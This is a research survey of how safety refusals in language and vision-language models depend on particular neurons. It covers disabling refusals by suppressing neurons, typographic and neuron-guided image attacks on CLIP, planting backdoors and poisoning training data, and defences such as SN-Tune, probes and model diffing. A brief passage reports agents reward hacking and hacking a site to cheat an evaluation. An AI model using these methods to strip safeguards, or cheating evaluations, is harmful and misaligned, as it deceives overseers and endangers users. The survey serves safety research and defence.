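Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, found that safety neurons made up a much smaller share, less than 1% of a model's parameters. They measured how much a layer's output changed without each neuron, and kept the neurons whose effect exceeded a threshold on every harmful request in a set, without comparing the model with an earlier version.

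Disabling about 0.5% of the neurons in Llama 2 7B Chat raised the rate of harmful replies from 4% to 87%, while disabling the same number of random neurons raised it to 6%. Across the three models tested, average scores for general knowledge and arithmetic fell by one to three points. This is some of the best evidence that safety behaviour depends on a small set of neurons that can be disabled with little loss of other abilities.

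Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found fewer still, between 48 and 130 in each of ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They tested whether replacing a neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests made a refusal less likely, and kept the neurons with a significantly larger effect than a control group.

| Study | What counts as a neuron | Rule for keeping it | Result |
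|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One MLP neuron | Among the 20,000 with the largest change | 2.9–5.7% of MLP neurons |
| Zhao and colleagues | A row or column of a weight matrix, in attention or MLP blocks | Matters on every harmful request | Under 1% of parameters |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | One number inside an attention or MLP block | Affects refusal more than control neurons do | About 0.01% of neurons |

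A neuron that contributes slightly to many refusals could easily be among Chen and colleagues' 20,000 but fail the other two tests. Chen and colleagues took 20,000 neurons from every model, so their percentages depend on the model's size. Gemma's 2.9% is lower than Llama 2's 5.7% because Gemma has about twice as many MLP neurons, and the difference doesn't mean that safety is more concentrated in Gemma.

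Differences in units and thresholds can't explain every disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of Llama 2 7B Chat's safety neurons in attention blocks, where Chen and colleagues didn't look. Zhao and colleagues also concluded that the first several layers handle safety together. *Tripwire* (2026) also studied a Llama 2 model, but it ranked neurons differently and found safety neurons mostly in the middle and upper layers, with almost none in the early layers.

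Zhao and colleagues also found that safety neurons are largely specific to a language. The overlap among English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese was usually below 30%, which may help explain why safety training in English works poorly in other languages. But *Who Transfers Safety?* identified a subset that several languages share, and suppressing it made models less safe in several languages at once.

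### Whether different searches find the same neurons

If safety training leaves one small mechanism, researchers should find mostly the same neurons whichever harmful requests they use. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten sets of requests and four published methods, including Zhao and colleagues'. They measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons found with all ten sets by the number found with at least one.

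For Zhao and colleagues' method, the overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across four models. It fell to 0.14–0.19 when Li, Su and colleagues excluded neurons that the method also selected on harmless requests. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from neurons that the models use for requests of any kind.

This measure is strict. Suppose each of the ten searches finds the same 100 neurons, plus ten that no other search finds. The shared neurons make up 91% of each set, but the searches find 200 different neurons in total, so the overlap is only 0.5. Llama 2 7B Chat's overlap of 0.16 is harder to attribute to the strictness of the measure, because at that level the shared neurons make up at most about two-thirds of an average set.

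Li, Su and colleagues' results show that the neurons a method finds also depend partly on the requests used to find them. In one model, the overlap seemed to settle as the researchers added nine sets of requests from the same source, then fell by 24% when they added one from another source. They don't dispute that the methods work for particular purposes.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence of redundancy. After silencing the neurons from their first search, they searched again and found backup neurons. In one model, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in three successive rounds. Across the ten models, they found only 38–78% of the final total in the first round.

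Silencing all these neurons cut refusals of direct harmful requests from 93% to about 6% in one model but only from 98% to 90% in another. Refusal in the first model therefore seems to depend on a small, separable mechanism, but something else must produce most refusals in the second.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, July 2026) compared methods for choosing neurons. The researchers studied rows of weight matrices and tried to add refusal instead of removing it. They used each method to find rows that pushed the model towards complying with harmful requests, then set those rows to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, zeroing the rows chosen by methods that trace a model's output back to individual rows raised refusals of requests involving hate or crime to 82–95%. The edited model refused at most 8% of matched harmless requests.

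Two of these methods, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), chose mostly different rows. Of the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3–6% were in both, yet both sets installed refusal. The choice of rows still mattered, since LRP's rows led to refusals on 81% of hateful requests, compared with 27% for random rows from the same layers. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a redundant subspace, where many different sets of rows are enough to install it.

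The experiment shows that refusals can be added in many ways. The refusals a model already makes could still depend on fewer parts, and Eswar and colleagues say they did not test whether any row is necessary. The edits were also less selective than the 8% suggests. On a harder test of harmless requests that look harmful, unnecessary refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. Some of the sets may therefore work partly by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds.

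The audit also found that a method can rank neurons consistently and still be wrong about which ones matter. Ranking rows by their average activation gave almost the same order with 8 texts as with 128, a correlation of 0.994. But removing the 30% of rows it ranked least important raised the model's perplexity to about 140,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and at 140,000 the model can barely predict it. Integrated Gradients gave a less consistent ranking, with a correlation of 0.965, but removing its least important rows left a perplexity of only 98.

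Selecting rows by average activation also failed the refusal test. Zeroing those rows was meant to raise refusals of hateful requests, but it lowered them from 49% to 12%. The overlap of more than 95% between Chen and colleagues' training runs is therefore weak evidence that they had found the right neurons. Their patching experiment, which had a random control, is much better evidence.

### One neuron and a fuse

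In the 2026 paper *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi of Apple reported that suppressing a single neuron was enough to disable refusal in each of seven open-weight models. They concluded that safety is not robustly distributed across a model's weights. This seems at first to conflict with redundancy, since backup neurons should be able to replace one that stops working.

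The finding shows what can disrupt refusal, not where refusal is stored. A signal may have to pass through one neuron on its way to a refusal, while many other neurons recognise the harmful request and compose the reply. A fuse is similar, because every lamp on its circuit goes out when it blows, although the fuse produces no light. If refusal were stored in one neuron, that neuron would have to recognise the request and compose the reply by itself.

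Kazemi and colleagues found that suppressing any one of the neurons they identified was enough to disable refusal. Refusal can't be stored entirely in each of several different neurons, so this result fits better with refusal depending on all of them, as a lamp depends on every fuse in its circuit.

Removing one neuron can stop a model from refusing even when other neurons also contribute to the refusal. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a total, and the model refuses when the total is above 9.5. Removing any one of them lowers the total to 9, so the model complies. If the model refused at any total above 5.5, someone would have to remove five neurons. Whether removing one neuron is enough depends on how many neurons contribute and how far the total is above the threshold. It can also depend on the strength of the intervention.

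Research on directions in the residual stream also suggests that many signals contribute to a single decision about whether to decline. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusing to help with a crime, saying that a question is incomplete, and explaining that the model can't do what the user asks. Each had its own direction, but strengthening any of them made the model decline more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model declined.

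Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated them, but the model still declined about 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Similarly, all kinds of refusal shared a core of learned features, while particular kinds had more specialised ones. Joad and colleagues argue that changing a single direction hides this structure because it can only increase or reduce refusal.

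More than one direction in a model's activations can affect whether it refuses a request for safety reasons. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several largely independent ones in Gemma 2 2B. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to keep several directions, each of which could cause refusals on its own.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that base models, which have had no safety training, already separate harmful from harmless text, and that safety training appears to connect that distinction to refusal. This makes the fuse comparison more plausible, since an intervention could break the connection while the model still recognises harm.

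The type of safety training also affects how much refusal depends on a few components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods in three models. Training on written reasoning about whether a request was safe changed how the models computed a refusal. But no method stopped refusal from depending on a few fragile components while also preserving the model's general abilities and keeping refusal correctable with small edits.

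Overall, the evidence suggests that many neurons contribute redundantly to refusals. Some of these neurons are also used for helpfulness, and different searches find different sets. But the decision to refuse can still be easy to disrupt, and in some models changing one neuron is enough.

### When a model stops refusing but gives nothing usable

A model can stop refusing without giving harmful help. Liu checked both whether the model refused and whether its reply contained content someone could act on. Changing one neuron could turn a refusal into fluent text on the requested topic with nothing usable in it. Only three of the six neurons Liu audited in Llama models led to usable content when changed, and that content appeared only later in the reply.

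Counting only refusals can therefore overestimate how much harm an intervention makes possible, and reading only the first few words of a reply may miss harmful content that comes later. Zhao and colleagues searched the replies for keywords, so the rise they reported, from 4% to 87%, doesn't show how many replies would have helped anyone cause harm.

Keyword matching can also miss refusals, because a model may stop using a stock phrase such as "I cannot" but still decline in other words. Li, Zhang and colleagues checked for this by having a language model judge the same replies. They divided the fall in judged refusals by the fall in stock phrases, and the ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across models. At 0.09, a drop of 50 percentage points in stock phrases would correspond to a drop of only 4.5 points in judged refusals, so the neurons in that model mostly controlled how it worded a refusal.

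Safety training can also affect how a model produces harmful text, separately from refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights involved in producing harmful text. In some safety-trained models, replies remained less harmful even with refusal disabled. In others the reduction in harm disappeared, which suggests that it had come from extra refusals. Disabling refusal may therefore leave other safeguards in some models but very little in others.

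### Harmful images

Vision-language models seem to handle harmful images differently from harmful text, and to rely heavily on words even when the words are inside a picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models by pairing harmful photographs with a neutral question that asked for the steps of the activity shown. The models refused between 10% and 93% of the time, compared with between 62% and 100% when the image contained harmful text instead.

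The same search that found 48 to 130 safety neurons for text found at most nine for images, and none in two of the models. One of those two rarely refused the images in the search, so there were few refusals to trace. Silencing the image neurons reduced refusals of images similar to those used to find them, but had no consistent effect on new images. These neurons may have responded to visual features of that collection rather than to harm.

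Li, Zhang and colleagues also removed directions from the models' activations. For images, the effect kept growing up to about 50 directions, while for text it levelled off after about five. They take this as evidence that safety is much more spread out for images. The text result only weakly supports that comparison, because in the model they describe in most detail, removing five text directions lowered refusals by only five percentage points, compared with one point for random directions. The neuron searches are better evidence that image safety doesn't depend on a few neurons.

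## What knowledge of neurons gives an attacker

How much an attacker gains from knowing about a model's neurons depends on which parts of the model they can reach:

| Access | Who has it | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Any user, and anyone who can put an object in front of the model's camera | The text or pictures the model receives |
| Training data | Anyone whose text or pictures a developer collects | What the model learns |
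| Weights | The developer, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Every parameter and activation |

At each level, the useful comparison is with what the attacker could do without knowing anything about neurons.

### A paper label on an apple

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI taped a piece of paper labeled "iPod" to an apple, and the image model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this answer than it had been about the unlabeled apple.

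CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and training makes the vectors for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with those of captions such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", then picks the closest. Pictures on the internet often contain words that also appear in their captions, so learning to read helps CLIP match the two. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* says OpenAI attributed the weakness to this joint training on text and images.

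Some of CLIP's neurons therefore respond both to a thing and to words or symbols for it. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a finance neuron that fires for piggy banks and for the string "$$$". The neuron passes only one number to later parts of the network, and that number doesn't show whether the picture contains a piggy bank or dollar signs. Suppose the score for "piggy bank" is twice the finance neuron's activation, and the score for "poodle" is twice a dog neuron's activation. If the dog neuron's activation is 4, dollar signs that push the finance neuron's activation above 4 will change the answer from "poodle" to "piggy bank", even if the dog neuron's activation stays the same.

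According to the contributor notes in Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford proposed the attack after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. To measure how often it worked, they wrote a word eight times across each of 1,000 photographs, changing about 7–8% of the pixels. They counted a success when the intended wrong answer became the top one:

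| Text added | Intended wrong answer | How the team found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Reading neurons | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Searching class names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Reading neurons | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | Reading neurons | 36.4% |

Examining neurons led the researchers to text that a search of class names would have missed, such as "$$$" for a piggy bank. But two of the three attacks found this way worked less often than "shark", which came from the search, as did the "iPod" label. Knowledge of neurons helped the researchers explain the attack and gave them more words to try. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* notes that even a six-year-old could carry out the attack, since it takes only a pen and no knowledge of neurons.

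Neurons are also only part of the mechanism. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied transformer-based CLIP models, whereas the 2021 study examined a convolutional one. They trained probes to read either the object or the written word from each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers, after a few attention heads that attend mainly to the part of the picture containing text. The MLP blocks, which contain the neurons, tended to make both kinds of information harder to read. Changing how strongly these heads attended to the picture changed the strength of the attack, so the heads help cause its effect.

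### Whether newer models still fail

Newer chatbots that accept images are much harder to fool with a handwritten label than CLIP-type models are. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words on them, then asked models to choose between the object and the word. The notes lowered the accuracy of 99 CLIP-type models by an average of 26 percentage points. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%, so it chose the word on the note about two times in three. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 8.

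The LLaVA family of open-weight chatbots uses the same CLIP model to process images, and its models lost between 14 and 59 points. The version with the largest language model lost the least. A weakness in one open-weight component can therefore carry over to a larger system, though a better language model seems to partly compensate for it.

Text written to suit a particular picture misleads models more often than an arbitrary word does. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini was right on 99% of the sticky-note pictures, but on only 55% of pictures with misleading text that another model had generated for them. Three smaller open-weight models scored between 4.5% and 17% on the second set.

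Lu and colleagues also tested whether the appearance or the meaning of the text matters more. Two models answered correctly on 57% of a sample of attacked pictures. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing the look of the words raised accuracy to 65%. Changing or removing their meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% the models scored on the original pictures. This fits the explanation from 2021 that the word matters because the model responds to its meaning.

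The newest models in these tests also follow false signs when they guess where a photograph was taken. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the writing in 5,111 scenes and tested 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. False place names raised the median error from 282 km to 1,347 km. In scenes where the researchers could find the false location on a map, 6.5–20.1% of guesses landed within 50 km of it, depending on the model.

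Being misled by a street sign is a less clear-cut failure than calling an apple an iPod, because a sign is normally good evidence of where a photograph was taken. All 20 models did better with the original signs than with blank ones, so a model that ignored signs would be harder to fool but worse at the task. The models also had to answer with coordinates alone, without working through the evidence. Telling models to watch for conflicts didn't reliably help. In a test of two models, it made Gemini 2.5 Flash detect more conflicts but GPT-4o-mini detect fewer.

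These tests of newer models show that an attacker can still mislead some of them with text in a picture, without knowing anything about neurons. None of the tests measured neurons, so they can't show whether the models fail for the same reason as CLIP.

### Misleading pictures without any writing

Knowledge of neurons gave a clearer advantage when researchers tried to fool CLIP with ordinary-looking pictures. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) looked for unintended associations in the model's neurons. Neurons in this version of CLIP have almost no direct effect on the output, and removing them reveals little because others compensate, so the researchers measured each neuron's effect through the attention heads in later layers.

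For each neuron, this effect was significant in fewer than 2% of pictures. It also lay mostly along one direction in the space where CLIP compares pictures with text, so the researchers could describe it with a short list of words. One neuron's list included both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car. If a neuron links two things, adding one to a picture might make CLIP more likely to identify the picture as the other.

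Gandelsman and colleagues used these associations to choose objects to add, and an image generator to make the pictures. CLIP then had to decide which of two classes each picture showed. The table gives the average number of pictures per 100 that fooled it, over three runs:

| Wrong answer | Words from relevant neurons | Words chosen without neurons | Words from random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
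| Dog classified as deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird classified as frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship classified as automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship classified as truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse classified as automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The middle column is the most useful comparison because it shows what an attacker could do with CLIP's text network alone. On average, words from relevant neurons fooled CLIP 9.7 times per 100 pictures, compared with 2.1 for words chosen without neurons. The advantage is small for birds and frogs, where results varied a lot between runs.

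Even with information about the neurons, most of the pictures failed, and people had to remove those that showed the wrong class or left out the right one. A written label works far more often, but a filter that looks for text wouldn't catch these pictures, and a person might not find them suspicious.

An attacker needs the model's weights to find the associations, but anyone who can submit a picture can use them. CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker could study their own copy and then target someone else's system that uses the same model.

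### Changing the training data

An attacker can influence a model by adding material to its training data before its neurons encode any concepts. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack, which required no knowledge of neurons, made the models write gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase.

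Such knowledge would be hard to use at this stage, because chance partly determines what each neuron comes to represent. Goh and colleagues found a Donald Trump neuron in every CLIP model they examined, but the other people with their own neurons varied from model to model. An attacker could expect a very prominent subject to get a neuron, but would not know which neuron it would be.

Neurons are more useful to an attacker who already has a trained model and can train it further. In 2018 Yingqi Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in several trained networks, including one that recognised faces, using triggers designed to activate particular neurons. They needed the weights but not the original training data.

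Developers can also accidentally make a model easier to fool through the way they select its training data. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one CLIP design trained on different data and found that accuracy on the sticky-note pictures ranged from 68% to 92%. A version trained on a large collection of web pictures scored 89%, while one trained on pictures that an OpenAI CLIP model had selected from that collection scored only 71%. That OpenAI model was easy to fool with text and may have favoured pictures that contained their own captions. An attacker who controlled the selection could therefore weaken a model without adding any pictures.

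### Changing the weights

Some language models depend heavily on a single parameter, which Mengxia Yu and colleagues called a "super weight" in 2024. Removing one from Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, raised its perplexity roughly a thousandfold and lowered its accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less damage.

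The super weight in Llama-7B is one of the 4,096 numbers in the output vector of a single MLP neuron in an early layer. It creates a huge value in one coordinate of the residual stream, and this value persists through later layers whatever the prompt is. Without the super weight, the model gives too much probability to common words such as "the". So a network can have many spare neurons for one behaviour and still depend on a single weight for all the text it generates.

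This is striking evidence of fragility, but it adds little to what an attacker with the weights could already do. They could ruin their own copy in many other ways, and anyone who used it would notice at once. Knowing which number matters would be more useful to someone who could corrupt only a tiny part of the memory on another person's server, since changing a random number would almost never have this effect.

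Small changes to an open-weight model can disable its refusals while leaving most of its abilities intact. Someone who alters a model can also mislead people who inspect it. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that a modified network can produce arbitrary feature visualizations while behaving almost normally.

### Whether the findings add risk

Some people argue that findings about refusal neurons add little risk, because anyone with a model's weights can already retrain it. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. Retraining can also teach a model new things, whereas changing a neuron mostly brings out what the model can already do. As Liu found, changing a neuron may also end a refusal without producing anything usable.

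Others reply that the findings make attacks even easier. Changing a few activations requires no training run or collection of examples, and a person can undo it immediately. The findings also show how weak refusals are as a safeguard, which matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights. A developer who expects refusals to survive release may accept risks they would otherwise avoid.

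Which side is right about cost depends on how many people would be put off by retraining a model but not by changing its neurons. That number is probably small if retraining costs less than $200, especially since people already share open-weight models with the safety training removed. It could be larger for the biggest models, which are much more expensive to retrain. The safeguards are thin either way, which is a reason to publish the findings as well as to worry about them.

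Arora and colleagues write that their circuit-tracing tool "may also enable intervening on model internals to produce harmful outputs". They consider the research beneficial on balance because it makes powerful AI systems more transparent and could help independent auditors. This judgement is reasonable, but their statement includes no estimate of the harm or the benefit.

The argument about retraining doesn't apply to attacks through the input. An attacker who shows a misleading picture to someone else's system can't retrain it, so a better way to find such pictures gives them a new capability. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that mass-produced misleading pictures could do harm, for example by making a system confuse a stop sign with a yield sign. They suggest that defenders could train models on the same pictures, but had not tested this. Westerhoff and colleagues accept that their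 photographs could help people design better attacks, but argue that researchers need a shared test to compare defences.

### Models behind an interface

Users of a closed model can't change its weights or activations, so results that depend on doing so don't carry over to it directly. Knowing which neuron matters in Llama doesn't help them either, because a separately trained model has different neurons.

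An attacker could gain access to a closed model's neurons if someone stole or leaked the weights, or if the developer let customers adjust the model's internal activations. An interface for further training would give customers a less direct way to alter the model. Some products that look closed may run on an open-weight model, in which case an attacker can study the same neurons on their own computer.

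An attacker might also use an open-weight model to find inputs that work on other models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that text optimised to defeat the safeguards of open-weight models sometimes worked on closed ones too. Their method didn't rely on knowing what individual neurons meant. Gandelsman and colleagues' pictures suggest that such knowledge could help with such a search, but they were tested on CLIP itself, so the test doesn't show that they would fool a different model.

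Lack of access to a model's internals limits outside defenders too. Lu and colleagues point out that these defenders can't use defences that change those internals, so a customer worried about misleading text in pictures can only change what they send to the model or check what comes back.

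## What knowledge of neurons gives a defender

A model's developer, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can monitor its neurons while it runs, train them further, or compare them before and after a change to the model. The test of a neuron method is how much better a defender does with it than with methods that ignore neurons.

### Neurons as detectors

Most tools that monitor a model's activations need training first. A probe needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and a sparse autoencoder needs a large sample of activations. A defender can use the model's own neurons without this extra training. If a neuron already fires on phishing emails, for example, the defender can use its activation to flag them.

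Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in open-weight models could detect harmful text. They chose the neurons as they did for steering, by what activates each one and what it writes. The neurons generally did better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Neurons are therefore most useful when a defender has no examples, such as when a new kind of fraud appears. The defender still has to decide how high an activation should trigger an alarm. If reviewers can read 1,000 of a day's million messages, the defender can flag the 1,000 that activate the neuron most. This requires no labels, but without them the defender can't tell how many harmful messages were missed. The reviewers' decisions would soon provide some labels, which the defender could use to train a classifier to replace the neuron.

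A neuron may also respond to a subject rather than to harm. One that fires on password cracking would probably fire whether the user is a criminal, a student or an administrator testing their own system. A classifier can learn from examples to distinguish some harmful requests from harmless ones, if the text contains signs of the difference.

In their study of safety neurons, also published as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), Chen and colleagues built a detector that reads the activations of these neurons before the model starts to reply and predicts whether the reply will contain harmful content. A developer could then block the reply before the model writes any of it. But many of these neurons also contribute to helpfulness, so a change in their activations doesn't always mean the reply will be harmful.

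Even Goodfire, where Cammarata works, has used trained probes when it had a specific behaviour to detect. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that monitor AI agents as they work and detect reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task by cheating. The company's example is a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

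### Training only the safety neurons

A defender can also try to make refusals harder to overcome by strengthening the neurons that contribute to them. In SN-Tune, Zhao and colleagues found a model's safety neurons, which in their work are rows or columns of weight matrices. They then trained the model on 50 documents in which it refuses harmful requests, setting the gradients of all other weights to zero so that only the safety neurons changed.

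The table compares SN-Tune with circuit breakers, a method that trains tens of millions of extra parameters to interrupt harmful output. It shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). The base models had no earlier safety training.

| Model | Before | Circuit breakers | SN-Tune |
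|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 93.5% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 70.8% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 98.8% | 90.5% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 100% | 92.5% | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 100% | 87.5% | 13.8% |

SN-Tune was only slightly better than circuit breakers on the first three models, but much better on the base models. It took two to four minutes of training per model, compared with 21 to 43. But this comparison doesn't show how much choosing safety neurons helped. Measuring that would require training the same number of random neurons on the same 50 documents.

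In the first three models, accuracy on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic rose by 0.4 to 6.4 percentage points. It's hard to see why training a model to refuse would improve its arithmetic, so some of these gains may be noise. These tests also don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

Later training can undo such gains. A model often becomes less safe when users train it further for their own purposes, even on harmless data. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to neurons that serve both safety and general abilities, because training for the new task changes them too. A variant called RSN-Tune therefore strengthens only the safety neurons that don't overlap with the general ones. After further training on school mathematics problems, 26% of attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded, compared with 41% without RSN-Tune. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the rate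 was 41% instead of 79%, which is still high.

Zhao, Ke and Huang (2026) developed a similar method, SafeTuning, in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*. They identified safety neurons by translating the model's internal representations into words, then trained the model further to reinforce those neurons. SafeTuning reduced the success of jailbreaks in several models and outperformed all four defences they compared it with. They also found that adjusting the activations of these neurons could make attacks succeed more than 97% of the time on average, so the same neurons are a good target for attackers.

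### Strengthening neurons without training

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, strengthened refusals without any training. They compared pairs of prompts that differ by one word, which makes one prompt harmful and the other harmless, and identified three kinds of component:

- detection heads, attention heads that attend more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement
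- safety neurons, MLP neurons that push the residual stream towards refusal
- refusal heads, attention heads that push the residual stream in the same direction while the model writes its reply

They doubled the output weights of the top 3% of each kind of head and multiplied those of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5, leaving every other weight unchanged. The table shows how often six models gave a safe reply to harmful requests under two kinds of attack, averaged over the models:

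| Strengthened components | Attack text found by optimisation | Attack text written by a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 9% |
| Detection heads | 66% | 36% |
| Refusal heads | 64% | 29% |
| Safety neurons | 72% | 34% |
| Both kinds of head | 75% | 50% |
| All three | 86% | 56% |

Of the components strengthened alone, safety neurons worked best against optimised text, and strengthening them together with the heads worked best on average. But the combination worked badly in Llama 3 8B. With both kinds of head strengthened, the model gave safe replies to 89% of the attacks written by a trained model. Adding the safety neurons reduced that to 27%, and reduced safe replies to plain harmful requests from 100% to 91%. Strengthening more components can make a model less safe, so a defender has to test each combination on each model.

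A defence can look stronger than it is when tested on a fixed set of attacks, because the attacker may have prepared them for the original model. Chu and colleagues therefore made the best edit for each model permanent and optimised new attack text against each edited model. Safe replies still rose from 43% to about 70% on average, which is good evidence that the edits did more than block old attacks. However, the Guanaco model improved only from 10% to 18%.

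The edits also had drawbacks. Chu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 1.7% on four standard tests, but Qwen2.5 lost almost 8 points on a test of physical common sense. Llama 2's perplexity rose from 11.6 to 18.4, a large increase for an edit meant not to affect ordinary text. Five of the six models also refused more harmless requests that look harmful. Mistral's refusal rate on these requests rose from 32% to 48%, so some of its added safety may come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

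Eswar and colleagues made a model refuse harmful requests by setting rows of its weight matrices to zero. Their edits for hate and crime rarely made the model refuse matched harmless requests, but made it refuse many more harmless requests that look harmful. The edits also made it worse at school mathematics problems. The added refusals carried over to a separate set of harmful requests, of which the edited models refused 76–98%.

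The method failed for medical and legal requests because few rows distinguished them from harmless ones. The edits had to remove many more rows, up to about 10% of the total, which lowered general-knowledge accuracy by about 45 points and left the model unable to solve the mathematics problems. Eswar and colleagues label their edited models unfit for deployment. The same method could in principle be reversed to remove refusals, so they withheld those edits.

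### Whether strengthening concentrates the risk

Strengthening a few neurons might remove a weak point or create a bigger one. Suppose again that ten neurons each add 1 to a total, and that the model refuses when the total is above 9.5. A defender can raise the total to 15 in two ways:

| Change | Total | Neurons an attacker must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Raise all ten neurons from 1 to 1.5 | 15 | 4 |
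| Raise one neuron from 1 to 6 | 15 | 1 |

A prompt that lowers the total by 3 fails against either version. The difference matters only to an attacker who can change the model itself.

SN-Tune may make a model's safety depend too heavily on a few neurons. It trains less than 1% of the model's parameters, chosen because safety already depends on them. Before any such training, Zhao and colleagues found that safety held up while they disabled a very small share of neurons, then collapsed abruptly at between 0.1% and 0.3%, depending on the model. If SN-Tune makes the model rely even more on the same neurons, an attacker with the weights would know which ones to target. The attacks used to test SN-Tune were all prompts, so the results don't show whether it creates this weakness. A direct test would be to disable the strengthened neurons and count how many it takes to stop refusals.

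The evidence of redundancy suggests otherwise. Zhao and colleagues found most of Llama 2 7B Chat's safety neurons in attention blocks, while 78% of the rows that one of Eswar and colleagues' methods selected in Llama 3.1 were in the gate and input weights of its MLP blocks. If refusals can come from so many places, a defender has many places to strengthen. Chu and colleagues' results suggest that spreading the change over several kinds of component usually helps. Work on "fail-closed" alignment addresses the problem more directly by training a model to keep several independent routes to refusal.

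Concentrating refusal in a few neurons is a minor concern for a closed model, because its users can't access the neurons. It's a real weakness in an open-weight model, but perhaps not a decisive one, since anyone with the weights can already retrain the model to stop refusing.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base version

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) can add behaviour that doesn't show up in ordinary tests. An auditor can look for it by comparing the model with the version it came from, which is called model diffing. Anthropic likens this to programmers reviewing an update by reading the 50 lines that changed instead of the whole million-line program.

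Neurons suit this approach because fine-tuning doesn't reorder them. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 keeps that position, so an auditor can compare it directly with the same neuron in the base model. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in their original training. A neuron that concerned food before fine-tuning probably still does, so the auditor can use existing descriptions to interpret a change.

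They used the comparison to find the neurons behind three kinds of planted behaviour:

- backdoors
- emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by another model, even though the text never mentions the trait

The results of a blind test appear in 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The test used 68 adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour and ten were clean. The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which received a folder for each model but no information about its training. It audited each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools:

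| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs and steering, plus neuron readings | 75% |

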